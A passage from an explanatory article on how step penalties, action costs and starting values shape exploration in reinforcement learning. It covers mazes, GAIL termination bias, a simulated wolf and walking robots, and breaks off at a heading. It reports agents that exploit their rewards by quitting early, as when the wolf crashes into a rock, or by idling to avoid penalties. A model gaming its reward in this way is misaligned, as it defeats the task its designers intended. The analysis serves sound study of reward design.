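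In one such maze of n squares, each square has one action that leads to the next square and one that leads back to each earlier square. Any learner that doesn't know in advance where the actions lead can need n³/6 − n/6 moves, or 220 for 11 squares, because it may have to try all of the roughly n²/2 backward actions and walk forward again after each one. Choosing actions at random takes more than (n − 1)! moves on average, or over 3.6 million for 11 squares.

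Most mazes have far fewer actions per state. Sowerby and colleagues restate the bound as proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. The corridor has two actions in every state, so the growth is at most quadratic in the number of states.

A learner can save moves by doing more computation between them. Koenig and Simmons's *Exploration with and without a Map* describes a variant of Q-learning that records the result of every action in a map. It simulates Q-learning on the map until the simulation selects an untried action, then takes the shortest known route to that action. In one family of mazes, plain Q-learning can need 62,475 moves or more with 101 squares, while the variant needs at most 3,974. The simulation replaces only moves whose results the learner already knows. It can't show where an untried action leads, so in the worst maze even the variant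 needs a cubic number of moves.

### Why starting values matter

The penalty encourages exploration only because the table's values start at zero. Every move loses a point, so an untried action, still valued at zero, looks better than it can be. Researchers call such starting values optimistic.

A designer can get the same search without a penalty by raising the starting values. If a learner loses c points per move and has a discount factor γ below 1, adding c/(1 − γ) to every value in its table cancels the penalty until it finds the goal, and the update for the new values is γ·max Q(s′, a′). Until then, a learner that starts at 0 and loses 1 point per move makes the same choices as one that starts at 1/(1 − γ) and loses nothing, provided both break ties the same way. With γ = 0.9, that starting value is 10.

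Koenig proves a closely related equivalence that includes arrival at the goal. If the only reward is 1 at the goal and the values start at 1/γ, a discounting learner behaves exactly like the penalised learner in the corridor. A value of γ^k in the discounting learner's table corresponds to −(k + 1) in the penalised learner's. Starting values of 1 give the same cubic bound, and the designer doesn't need to adjust them to the discount factor.

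A penalty for each move can't help a learner whose starting values are too low. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat worked out the threshold in *Reward function and initial values*. If each move brings a reward r (negative for a penalty), the threshold is r/(1 − γ), the return from wandering forever. Learners with starting values above this threshold explore systematically. At the threshold they choose at random, and below it they keep returning to places they have already visited, which Matignon and colleagues call "moving round in circles".

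With a penalty of 1 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is −10. If the table starts below that, at −20, the first move changes an action's value to −1 + 0.9·(−20) = −19, so the tried action looks better than the untried ones, and the learner repeats it.

Matignon and colleagues tested the effect of starting values with a simulated mouse on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where each intended move succeeded with probability 0.6. The mouse received a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and nothing otherwise, so the threshold for starting values was 0. With starting values above 0, the mouse found the cheese sooner in the first trials than with values of 0, but it took more steps in later trials because it was still exploring. They show no results for values below 0 because those mice took too long to reach the cheese.

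Noise also weakens the guarantee. A few unlucky results can push the estimate of a good action's value below its true value, and a learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate may then never try it again. In *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning* (2005), Lim and DeJong studied noisy chains with a hard-to-reach reward of 10 at one end and an easy reward of 1 at the other. Learners with low starting values quickly settled for the reward of 1. They chose a random action a tenth of the time and could escape only through a long run of such choices, so even a learner that moved purely at random did better. Learners with optimistic starting values learned faster, and their advantage grew exponentially with the length of the chain.

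Lim and DeJong also proved that with optimistic values and a small enough learning rate, an update is unlikely to leave any value far below its true value. But optimism wasn't always fastest. In a chain with a single goal, learners with low positive starting values did somewhat better, because the optimistic ones needed many updates to bring their estimates down.

### The difference between a good move and a bad one

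A learner that has found the goal still has to learn the shortest way there. Its success depends partly on the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. When the gap is small, small errors in the value table can make the wrong action appear best.

Sowerby and colleagues compared three reward functions on a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95, where the learner starts at one end and the goal is at the other. The smallest action gaps were:

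| Reward | Action gap |
|---|---|
| +1 at the goal | 0.0024 |
| −1 per step | 0.0485 |
| both | 0.0509 |

The first two numbers follow from the length of the chain. On the first square, the goal reward of 1 is worth 0.95^59, or about 0.0485. A wasted move delays the reward by one step, which reduces that value by 5 percent, or about 0.0024. With a step penalty, a wasted move adds one more penalty to a journey of 59 moves, for a discounted loss of 0.0485. With both the goal reward and the step penalty, the learner loses the sum of these two amounts.

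In the experiment, the two reward functions with a penalty did about equally well, and both led to faster learning than the goal reward alone. However, the 20-fold difference in the gap arises because Sowerby and colleagues limited every reward to between −1 and +1. Without that limit, a goal reward of 20 would also give a gap of 0.0485. The larger reward still wouldn't help a learner whose values start at zero to find the goal for the first time, because those values would stay at zero until the learner reached it.

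A larger step penalty isn't always better. In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022) give an example using the same lava grid as Sowerby and colleagues, where reaching either the goal or the lava ends the episode. The agent receives −1 for the lava, 0 for the goal and −0.9 on every other square, with a discount factor of 0.9. Wandering forever then has a return of −9, so falling into the lava loses less, and the best policy neither heads for the goal nor avoids the lava well. They prove that such a policy can't be optimal if the return from wandering forever lies strictly between the lava's reward and the goal's, which in this grid means a penalty below 0.1 per step.

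### Random resets in Mountain Car

A table has a separate entry for each action in each state. Larger problems need neural networks, where an update for one state also changes the values of others, so the proofs about tables don't apply to them. An experiment from March 2026 suggests that a step penalty can still make exploration easier with a neural network.

In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) trained networks on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They extended the valley on the left, which made the exit harder to find by chance. During training, they returned the car to its starting point at random moments without erasing what the networks had learned.

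When the only reward was +1 at the exit, moderate reset rates helped the car reach the exit more often during training, and more of the 2,048 runs at each rate learned to get out within 200 steps. Very frequent resets did harm because the car couldn't build up enough speed. When the reward was −1 per step, the learning curves for different reset rates largely overlapped, and the highest rates slightly reduced performance. Resets didn't help with either reward in the ordinary, shallower valley.

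According to the paper, a penalty gives the network something to learn from on every step, so finding the exit is no longer the main difficulty. That fits the corridor, where the penalised table changes from the first move. But the comparison doesn't measure how much the penalty itself sped up learning, or show whether optimistic starting values are the reason. Starting the network's values at −1/(1 − γ), which is −50 for γ = 0.98, would test this directly. If the mechanism is the same as in the maze, the penalty should then stop helping the car explore, and resets should become useful again.

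### Language models and negative rewards

Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) reported in *Semantic Bandits* that language models also explore more after negative rewards than after positive ones. Their task was a three-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly picks one of three options and sees its reward. The options were worth 75, 50 and 25 on average in one condition and −25, −50 and −75 in the other, which is equivalent to adding a penalty of 100 per turn. Since the number of turns was fixed, the penalty couldn't change which option was best, but the models tried more of the options when the rewards were negative.

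In a second experiment, Austin and colleagues fixed the model's first choice, gave it a reward between −2 and 2, and recorded whether the model switched on the next turn. For two open models, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B, the probability of switching jumped when the reward fell below zero, while the size of the reward had no clear effect.

A learner whose value estimates all start at 0 would show the same jump. After a reward of −0.1 or −2, the untried options at 0 look better, so it switches. After +0.1 or +2, it keeps choosing the same option, even if another is worth far more. The names of the options also had an effect similar to unequal starting values. The models tended to stick with an option with a positive label such as "phenomenal" when its rewards were positive, but were much less likely to when its rewards were negative.

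Unlike a table learner, a language model has no table in which untried options are worth zero. Austin and colleagues suggest that it compares rewards with a scale learned from its training text. One could test this by stating in the prompt that all rewards lie between −100 and 0. The model should then treat a reward of −25 as good and explore less, while a table learner would be unaffected by the statement.

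In a maze, a penalised learner searches efficiently because low values spread back from explored squares to the squares that lead to them. The bandit has only one state, so it can't be used to test whether a language model does anything similar. The evidence is also thin. Each condition of the main experiment had 10 runs, and the switching experiment had 20. The third model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, often tried all the options anyway, and its switching depended on the sign of the reward in only one combination of labels and scenario.

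### Traps

So far every maze has allowed the learner to recover from a mistake. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, consider robots that can get into places they can't leave, such as a staircase indoors or a steep slope outdoors. They show that if the agent loses reward for every action and doesn't discount future rewards, the plan with the highest expected return is certain to reach the goal, provided some plan can guarantee reaching it. With discounting, neither an action penalty nor a goal reward ensures this.

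Suppose a robot loses 1 point per move, with γ = 0.9, and can take a safe route of 20 moves or a shortcut of 2. At the end of the shortcut, it falls down a staircase with probability p and then loses a point per step forever. The safe route has a total discounted penalty of (1 − 0.9^20)/0.1, or about 8.8. The shortcut's expected penalty is 1.9 for the two moves plus 8.1p for the risk of falling, which is finite because later penalties are discounted. The shortcut is therefore better unless p is above about 85 percent. A goal reward with the same discount factor gives the same threshold. Without discounting, a robot that falls loses infinitely many points, so any chance of falling rules out the shortcut.

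Koenig and Liu explain this by showing that a discounting agent behaves like one that is optimistic about risk, giving too much weight to the chance of a quick success. They also describe how to remove the problem while keeping standard planning programs.

Their guarantee applies to planning, where the agent already knows the probabilities. A penalised learner that still has to discover them is in more danger, with or without discounting. An untried step onto the staircase has a value of 0, higher than the value of anything the learner has tried, so the learner will take that step as soon as it reaches the top. Koenig's cubic bound doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the learner can reach the goal from every square.

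## Two games in which a penalty stopped the search

In a maze, losing a point for every move can speed up the search, but in two other games a small penalty stopped it. The agents weren't yet good enough to earn the reward, so every attempt lost them more than it gained, and they learned to stop trying. A simulated wolf ended the game instead, and agents on a hidden path stayed on safe squares until time ran out.

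### The wolf that ran into a rock

In 2021 a story about a simulated wolf spread across the Chinese internet. Researchers had built a game in which a wolf hunts sheep and trained a program to control the wolf. The newsletter ChinAI, which translates Chinese writing about AI, lists the rewards in an issue titled *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*. The wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a boulder, and lost 0.1 for each second of delay. After 20,000 training iterations, the wolf was getting worse at catching sheep. It had learned to run into a boulder, which killed it and stopped the time penalty.

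These rewards work well for a wolf that can hunt. If it catches a sheep after 10 seconds, it scores 9. But suppose a game lasts 20 seconds and a beginner has a 5 percent chance of catching a sheep, and only at the very end. Chasing then earns 0.5 points on average and loses 2 to the time penalty, for an expected return of −1.5. Crashing immediately scores about −1. Standing still for the whole game scores −2, so the wolf can't avoid the penalty by resting.

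With a catch probability of p, chasing is worth 10p − 2, so it beats crashing only if p is above 10 percent. In a game of T seconds, the threshold is (T − 10)/100. Crashing is therefore never better than chasing in a 10-second game, while in a 60-second game chasing is better only if p is above 50 percent.

In the 20-second game, a penalty above 2 for hitting the rock would have removed the incentive to crash, because crashing would have been worse than standing still. Any chance of success would still have made chasing better than standing still. The lava grid in *Tiered Reward* had the same fault as the wolf game, since falling into the lava lost the agent less reward than wandering around.

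One of the designers, Sdust, said in a video that the main problem was too little training. When the researchers trained the wolves for more iterations, the wolves improved and eventually learned to catch sheep. This explanation is plausible because a skilled wolf does far better by hunting than by crashing. But a wolf that usually crashes gets little practice at hunting, so it has to learn from the few chases it starts by chance. If it chases sheep in 1 game out of 100 and succeeds in 5 percent of those, it makes 10 catches in 20,000 games. ChinAI reports no comparison in which only the amount of training changed, so Sdust's account is the only evidence that more training solved the problem.

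Many people on Chinese social media saw their own burnout in the wolf. One compared the sheep to promotions that temporary workers will never get, and the rock to *tangping*, or "lying flat", a popular term for refusing to work overtime. Others blamed the designers' choice of rewards.

### Termination bias in imitation learning

Better evidence for this kind of quitting comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. In a common method called GAIL, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. It outputs D, the probability that an action came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward when D is higher. Designers have used three formulas for this reward:

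- log D, which is always negative
- −log(1 − D), which is always positive
- log D − log(1 − D), which can be either

All three rewards rank the actions at a single step in the same order, but they differ in how much the agent gains or loses by taking another step at all. When the discriminator can't tell the two apart (D = 0.5), the rewards are −0.69, +0.69 and 0.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced a common failure to the usual software implicitly giving the agent zero reward after an episode ends. The agent therefore has an incentive to end the episode in any way it can if its rewards are always negative, and never to finish if they are always positive.

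Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the first tendency termination bias and the second survival bias. They measured both in four small grid worlds. In the first, an empty room, the episode ended only when the agent reached the goal. In the second, a room with four coloured doors, opening any door ended the episode, but only the red one counted as a success. In the third, the agent had to open a red door and then a blue one, and the episode ended as soon as the blue door opened. In the fourth, touching either the goal or lava ended the episode.

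The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the agent succeeded. Each figure comes from three training runs, with 20 test episodes per run.

| Reward for each step | Empty room | Four doors | Red, then blue | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant −0.69 | 100 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Always negative | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Positive or negative | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

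In the second row, Jena and colleagues fixed D at 0.5, so the agent learned nothing from the demonstrations and lost 0.69 at every step, which is a pure step penalty. In the empty room, this penalty was enough to teach the agent the whole task, because it could stop the penalty only by reaching the goal. With four doors, the agent went to the nearest one. That door is red a quarter of the time, and Jena and colleagues report a success rate of 25 percent in their text but 38 percent in their table. In the world with two doors, the agent never succeeded, presumably because opening the blue door straight away was quicker.

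A discriminator that learned from the demonstrations mostly corrected this, since the agent then received a larger penalty for opening the wrong door than the right one. The agent still succeeded less often than with a reward that could be positive or negative. Jena and colleagues explain this reward's advantage by considering an ideal discriminator that gives +R for each of the expert's actions and −R for any other. An agent that quits early then gives up positive rewards it could have earned by copying the expert.

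That argument works less well for an untrained agent. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that such an agent is easy to tell from an expert, so even a reward that can take either sign is mostly negative at first. If D is 0.1, for example, the reward is −2.2 per step. They report that at this stage agents commonly learned to finish episodes early instead of imitating the expert. Something similar happened to the wolf, which was also penalized before it had the skill to earn anything. The agents in Jena and colleagues' small grids evidently got past this stage.

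The bias can go unnoticed because two programs with the same name may use different formulas. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a test with three states, in which the agent can either move back and forth between two of them until time runs out or go to the third and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so ending early is best only in the −1 version. One implementation of GAIL succeeded in the −1 version and failed in the +1 version. Two others matched the expert in the +1 version but did worse than random choice in the −1 version. When the bias happens to favour the right behaviour, such a program can seem to have learned from the expert when it has mostly responded to the sign of its rewards.

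### Giving a reward to the time after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to stop treating the end of an episode as worth zero. They add an imaginary state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it. If this reward is r_end per step and the discount factor is γ, the final step of the episode is worth

final reward = r(last step) + γ·r_end/(1 − γ)

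An agent that ends the episode where the expert would have continued can keep losing reward after the end. If the expert finishes quickly, the agent can learn that finishing is good. In practice, Kostrikov and colleagues trained the agent on transitions into the imaginary state, because computing the sum directly made learning much less stable. They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. With an always-positive reward and no learned value for the end, the arm failed completely after 600 human demonstrations, but with the learned value it quickly learned to imitate them.

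The equivalent for the wolf would be to keep subtracting 0.1 per second after a crash until the 20 seconds are up. Crashing would then be worth −3, compared with −1.5 for chasing. The penalty should still stop when the wolf catches a sheep, so it has a reason to hurry.

A single value for every kind of ending can't make that distinction. In the room with four doors, the agent enters the same imaginary state whichever door it opens. The expert enters that state through the red door, so the discriminator learns to associate the state with the expert, and the agent can collect the same reward by opening any other door. Jena and colleagues found that Kostrikov's method succeeded in 26 percent of episodes there, and in 70 and 76 percent in the other two worlds with several endings. They tested their own version of the method, which used a different learning algorithm and learned more slowly than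 the other methods, so their implementation may explain some of the shortfall. A separate value for each ending might solve the problem, but the designer would have to know which endings to distinguish.

### The hidden path

The second game gives the agent no quick way to end the episode. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (August 2026) trained agents on MysteryPath, the task in which a small penalty reduced every success rate to zero. The agent must follow an invisible path from a fixed starting square to a visible goal. If it steps off, it falls and returns to the start, but the path stays the same until the episode ends, so the agent has to find the path by trial and error and remember which squares were safe. Each episode has a new path and lasts at most 128 steps.

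The agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. In one condition they also lost 1/128, or about 0.008, for each step off the path. This penalty does not change the best policy. Malegaonkar and colleagues compared six types of network, five with a memory and one without, and trained each ten times for 20 million steps. Without the penalty, the networks with a memory reached the goal in 14 to 20 percent of test episodes, and the network without one reached it in 6 percent.

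Even a penalty this small can reduce these rates to zero, because it can make searching a net loss for an agent that rarely reaches the goal. Twenty wrong steps lose the agent 20/128, or 0.156, while the goal is worth 1, so an agent that expects to make 20 wrong steps gains from searching only if its chance of success is above about 16 percent. The networks with a memory barely reached that level after full training without the penalty, and they must have been far below it at the start. Discounting raises the threshold further. With the study's discount factor of 0.995, a goal reached at step 100 is worth 0.61 at the start of the episode. If the 20 wrong steps are spread evenly over those 100 steps, the agent needs a chance of success of about 20 percent.

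Standing still, by contrast, has a return of zero. For the last 80 percent of training, the median number of falls per episode was zero. The agents' choices remained highly random, but only among actions that kept them on safe squares. Many learning algorithms rely on random choices to explore, but here the randomness produced no exploration.

The same thing nearly happened without a penalty. In another condition, Malegaonkar and colleagues gave the agents a reward of about 0.0008, a tenth the size of the penalty, each time they re-entered a familiar square. The success rate of the networks with a memory fell to between 2 and 7 percent. The agents evidently responded to the difference in reward between familiar and unfamiliar squares, and it mattered little whether that difference came from penalizing one or rewarding the other.

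Researchers have long used Deep Sea, a deliberate version of this trap that appeared in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017). An agent starts at the top left of a grid with N rows and N columns, and each step takes it down one row and either left or right. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, while moves left carry none. A treasure worth 1 is at the bottom right, and the agent reaches it only by moving right every time. The penalties for a full attempt total just 0.01, but with N = 20 an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million episodes. Until the agent finds the treasure, the penalty makes moving left look best everywhere, as *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) notes.

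Deep Sea also shows that a small penalty doesn't have to stop an agent that plans its exploration. An agent can value a move to the right because it leads to a square where there is something to learn, even if the agent learns nothing from the move itself. An agent whose algorithm does this finds the best policy within N episodes, because in each episode it learns how to move right from at least one more square on the diagonal. When N is 20, it needs at most 20 episodes instead of a million. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a collection of small tests, includes Deep Sea to check whether an agent can explore this way.

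### Exploration bonuses that restarted the search

Malegaonkar and colleagues got the agents on the hidden path moving again with an exploration bonus. They tried two, E3B and NovelD. E3B gives some reward at every step, and more when the current observation differs from earlier ones in the episode. NovelD gives a reward only when the agent sees something for the first time in the episode, and only if it is also less familiar from training as a whole than what the agent saw just before.

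With the penalty in place, either bonus raised the success rates of two of the newer network types, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet, from zero to between 55 and 59 percent, about what they achieved with a bonus and no penalty. Two older types, GRU and LSTM, reached only 13 to 17 percent, and the network without a memory stayed at about zero. A bonus leads an agent to try new squares, but the agent also has to remember what it found there.

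Averaged over training, E3B's bonus per step was 2.6 times the penalty, and NovelD's was only 0.3 times. Because NovelD worked just as well for GatedDeltaNet, Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus doesn't have to exceed the penalty. But the averages don't settle this, because NovelD concentrates its bonus on first visits. If it gave a bonus on one step in ten, each bonus would be about three times the penalty, which is more than enough to outweigh the risk of a fall when the agent tries a new square. A direct test would compare the bonus and the penalty on first visits alone.

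Malegaonkar and colleagues also argue that the agents without a bonus stayed frozen because they never saw the goal reward. In their records, no test episode without a bonus reached the goal in 20 million steps, while agents with a bonus first succeeded after as few as 409. But the agents ran 16 copies of the game for 512 steps each before their first update, so a bonus couldn't have changed their behavior in the first 8,192 steps. Agents without a bonus behaved the same way then and should sometimes have reached the goal just as early by chance. The early successes therefore can't be an effect of the bonus, although the large difference in final success rates remains.

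The size of the bonus also matters. In a version of the game without the penalty, Malegaonkar and colleagues made E3B about three times as strong, and the performance of two networks that had benefited from the weaker bonus collapsed. They ran this test only once per network. A bonus can also hurt performance when the ordinary reward already guides the agent. In a version that gave a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, adding E3B lowered the average success rate of the networks with a memory from 49 to 39 percent.

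On the hidden path, novelty is a good guide because the goal lies beyond squares the agent hasn't tried. Novelty can mislead an agent elsewhere, as Viteri and colleagues show with their machine, which has an alarm and a display of random digits. The inspection would turn off the display, so a bonus for rarely seen observations makes the best policy skip it whenever the score covers 64 steps or more. A bonus for control over future observations has the same effect, since the agent can influence the digits on the display. These results apply to policies that maximise only the bonus. An agent that also receives a reward for its task may do better, but too large a bonus could still lead it to the display.

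### Quitting and idling

The wolf and the agents on the hidden path avoided their penalties in different ways because the designers charged for different things. The wolf lost reward for time, so standing still was expensive and it looked for a way to end the game. The agents on the path lost reward only for wrong steps, so they could wait for free. (Some simulated robots that pay for force also learn to stand still.)

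The wolf game can produce either behaviour. The figures in the table are again for a 20-second game and a wolf with a 5 percent chance of a catch, and they leave out the short run to the rock.

| What the designer charges 0.1 for | Chase | Crash at once | Stand still | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | chase |
| Each second until the game ends | −1.5 | −1 | −2 | crash |
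| Each second of running | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | stand still |
| Each second, even after a crash | −1.5 | −3 | −2 | chase |

The wolf needs a 10 percent chance of a catch before chasing is better than crashing into the rock, but a 20 percent chance before chasing is better than standing still without a penalty.

A designer who watches the wrong statistic may mistake quitting or idling for progress. Quitting shortens episodes, which can look like efficiency. In the room with four doors, Jena and colleagues found that the always-negative reward led to shorter episodes and a lower success rate than the reward that could be positive or negative. Idling produces long episodes with no falls, which can look like caution. On the hidden path, an agent with the GatedDeltaNet network and the E3B bonus fell about 7 times per episode, losing 0.055, and reached the goal about 60 percent of the time. Without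 a bonus, it avoided falling but never reached the goal.

Being able to idle without a penalty doesn't always lead to a collapse. Malegaonkar and colleagues ran a similar test in a second maze, where the agent sees an object near the start, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at a junction. Each move carried a penalty of 1/845, and episodes lasted up to 845 steps. The penalty lowered the success rates of the two best networks from 86 to 79 percent and from 76 to 68, but none of the networks stopped trying. The paper attributes this to the maze having no state where the agent can wait without a penalty, but its appendix mentions an action called "done" that has no penalty and would let the agent wait.

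A more likely explanation is that an untrained agent in the second maze has a good chance of success. An agent that reaches the junction and guesses is right half the time. If it takes 50 moves to get there, it loses 0.06 and gains 0.5 on average, so trying is worth far more than waiting. On the hidden path, guessing almost never leads to the goal.

A designer can also penalize idling. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, using a small language model that carried out household tasks, such as finding a butter knife, cleaning it and putting it away, in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. Agents trained on these tasks often repeat an action that has already failed until they run out of steps. Dupty and colleagues therefore subtracted 1/40 of the reward for success whenever an observation repeated an earlier one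 from the same episode. An agent that repeats itself 40 times loses as much as it would gain by succeeding, while a step that reveals something new carries no penalty.

To isolate the effect, they trained two agents with the same settings, one with the charge and one without, and tested both after 100 training steps. In rooms that neither agent had seen before, the results were:

| | No charge | Charge for repeats |
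|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeated an earlier observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Different places visited per episode | 4.87 | 6.88 |
| Episodes in which the agent found the object | 64.8% | 85.9% |

The agent with the charge also succeeded considerably more often. During training, it began to explore more widely before its success rate rose, which fits the idea that the charge worked by improving the search. But there was only one training run of each kind, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

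On the hidden path, this rule would penalize an agent for standing still. It would also penalize most falls, because each one returns the agent to a starting square it has already seen, but waiting would no longer be a way to reduce the penalty. Dupty and colleagues prove that when episodes have a fixed length, the agent that sees the most different things receives the smallest total penalty. This guarantee no longer holds if an agent can end the episode by failing, and an agent that has nothing new left to see may then do best to quit, as the wolf did.

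## Simulated vehicles and walking robots that pay for force

The agents on the hidden path avoided their penalty by standing still. Robots that learn to drive or walk can often do the same. To save the battery and reduce wear on the motors, their designers subtract an energy penalty from the reward, which is an action cost that depends on how hard the motors work.

### How designers write the cost

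The usual form is

reward = task reward − weight × effort

For a simple vehicle, effort is often measured as the square of the force, so halving the force cuts the penalty per step to a quarter. For a robot with joints, designers start from torque, the twisting force a motor applies to a joint. Torque times the joint's speed is mechanical power. The table shows the penalty that five common formulas give, before weighting, for a joint whose motor applies 10 newton-metres.

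| Measure of effort | Joint turns with the motor at 2 rad/s | Joint holds still | Joint turns against the motor at 2 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque × speed | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| Absolute value of torque × speed | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Torque × speed, positive part only | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute torque | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Squared torque | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first formula rewards the robot for braking. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) penalizes only positive power, because a walking robot needs some joints to absorb energy at each step. None of the three power formulas penalizes holding a heavy load still, although a motor draws current to do so. *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (Peri, Perincherry and colleagues, 2025) therefore penalizes absolute torque, which is roughly proportional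 to the current. *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026) combines the first formula with squared torque.

A time penalty, unlike a force penalty, applies even when the agent does nothing. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Mountaincarcontinuous*, a version of the Mountain Car task, scores time and force separately. A parked car loses 1 on the time score at every time step and nothing on the force score, which penalizes the square of the force.

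### The car in the valley

The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous* defines the standard version of the task, which penalizes only force. A car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right. At full force, its engine supplies only 60 percent of what the steepest slope requires, so the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The force a lies between −1 and 1, and each step subtracts 0.1·a² from the reward. Reaching the top adds 100 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 999 steps.

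An agent that pushes at full force for 100 steps and then gives up loses 10 in penalties, so the attempt is worth making only if the chance of reaching the top is above 10 percent. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold rises to about 17 percent because the reward comes at the end and is discounted more than the penalties. Without discounting, an agent that never gives up loses 99.9 in a failed episode and earns a net 90 if it reaches the top at step 100, so it needs a chance of about 53 percent.

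An agent that has never seen the top has no more reason to expect such a chance than the agents on the hidden path had. Here the cost even tells the agent which way to change. The slope of −0.1·a² is −0.2·a, so whichever way the car is pushing, a weaker push brings more reward. A learning algorithm that follows this slope reduces the force until the car stops. A step penalty has no such slope, because it is the same for every force. (Computation is free under an energy cost, but the usual learning algorithms for this task can't replace a drive with a thought experiment.)

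Using less force raises the return, which misleads the agent only until it finds the top of the hill. After that, the best policy is to use the least force that still gets the car there. With any less, the car misses the goal and loses the whole reward of 100.

### A search that ignores the reward

*GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) separated the search for the goal from the learning that follows. It started from DDPG, a standard algorithm that adjusts a neural network in the direction it estimates will raise the return. DDPG explores by adding random noise to the actions or to the network's weights.

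In the first stage of their method, a procedure called a goal exploration process ignores the reward. It runs five episodes with random policies and records, for each episode, the range of positions the car covered, the farthest point it reached and the energy it spent. It then picks 45 random combinations of these three numbers as targets. For each target, it finds the stored policy that came closest, changes it slightly at random, runs the new version and stores the outcome. In the second stage, DDPG learns from all the recorded steps, including their rewards.

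Colas and colleagues first compared how soon each method reached the top, running 1,000 trials per method. Goal exploration took 3,875 steps on average with a simple policy and 3,773 with a network like DDPG's. DDPG reached the top within 50,000 steps in only 42 percent of trials with noise on the weights, and in 22 percent with noise on the actions. The five random episodes can last 4,995 steps in total, so goal exploration typically succeeded before choosing any target. Colas and colleagues conclude that the task is easy unless the reward misleads the algorithm.

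The two methods differ in more than their use of reward, however. A random policy always responds the same way to the same state, so its pushes on the car can add up, whereas random noise added to the actions tends to cancel out. Some of DDPG's difficulty may therefore come from its noise. Running DDPG without the force penalty would separate the two explanations, but the study doesn't include such a run.

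The second stage added little in the valley, where DDPG did slightly better with the recorded steps than without them, but worse than goal exploration alone. It was more useful on Half-Cheetah, where a simulated two-legged runner is rewarded for forward speed at every step and penalized by the same 0.1 times squared force. The recorded steps raised the average return of DDPG's best policy from 5,445 to 6,118, while goal exploration alone reached 2,140.

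Half-Cheetah also shows that the energy cost alone doesn't stop a learner. DDPG eventually did about as well there without action noise as with it, but in the valley it did poorly without noise. A runner that pushes a little and moves a little earns something immediately, while the car earns nothing until it reaches the top.

### Why a walking robot kept moving

In the best-known study of energy costs in walking robots, the reward also paid for every bit of progress. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a four-legged robot in simulation and then ran it on real ground. They didn't tell it how to move its legs. Apart from small penalties for drifting sideways and turning, the reward at each step was

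reward = −20·|v − v*| − 0.04·P + 20·v*

where v is the forward speed, v* the target speed and P the mechanical power. The last term is a bonus for staying upright, since the episode ends if the robot tips or sinks too far.

As long as the robot is no faster than its target, the formula simplifies to 20·v − 0.04·P. Standing still earns nothing, and moving forward earns a positive reward if it takes less than 500 joules per metre. The trained robot used between 31 and 91 per metre, presumably in joules, so the energy penalty was far too small to make the reward for walking negative and could only influence how the robot walked.

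The bonus also removed the incentive to end the episode early. Without it, a robot with a target speed of 0.9 metres per second would lose 18 points of reward for every step it stood still, and could stop the loss by falling over, much as the wolf did by hitting a rock.

Even so, the robot first learned to stand still and use very little energy, by about epoch 500 of 15,000, and only then began to walk. Fu and colleagues had set a minimum for the randomness of its actions, so it could never stay completely still. Any small movement forward earned a reward, unlike a small push in the valley.

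The robot learned a different gait for each target speed. For comparison, Fu and colleagues ran a conventional controller with hand-coded footfall patterns.

| Target speed (m/s) | Learned gait | Energy per metre, learned | Energy per metre, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | walk | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 | trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 | bounce, similar to a gallop | 90.7 | 93.9 |

Without the energy cost, the robot rapidly tapped its feet, which could burn out real motors. Even with the cost, natural gaits appeared only when the ground was slightly uneven. On perfectly flat ground, all ten training runs ended in unnatural, unstable gaits. When Fu and colleagues trained one network for all speeds at once, it learned to walk and trot but never discovered bouncing, even though trotting wastes energy at high speed and the energy cost therefore favored bouncing. They solved this by having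 the network first imitate the three separately trained robots.

### When the weight is too high

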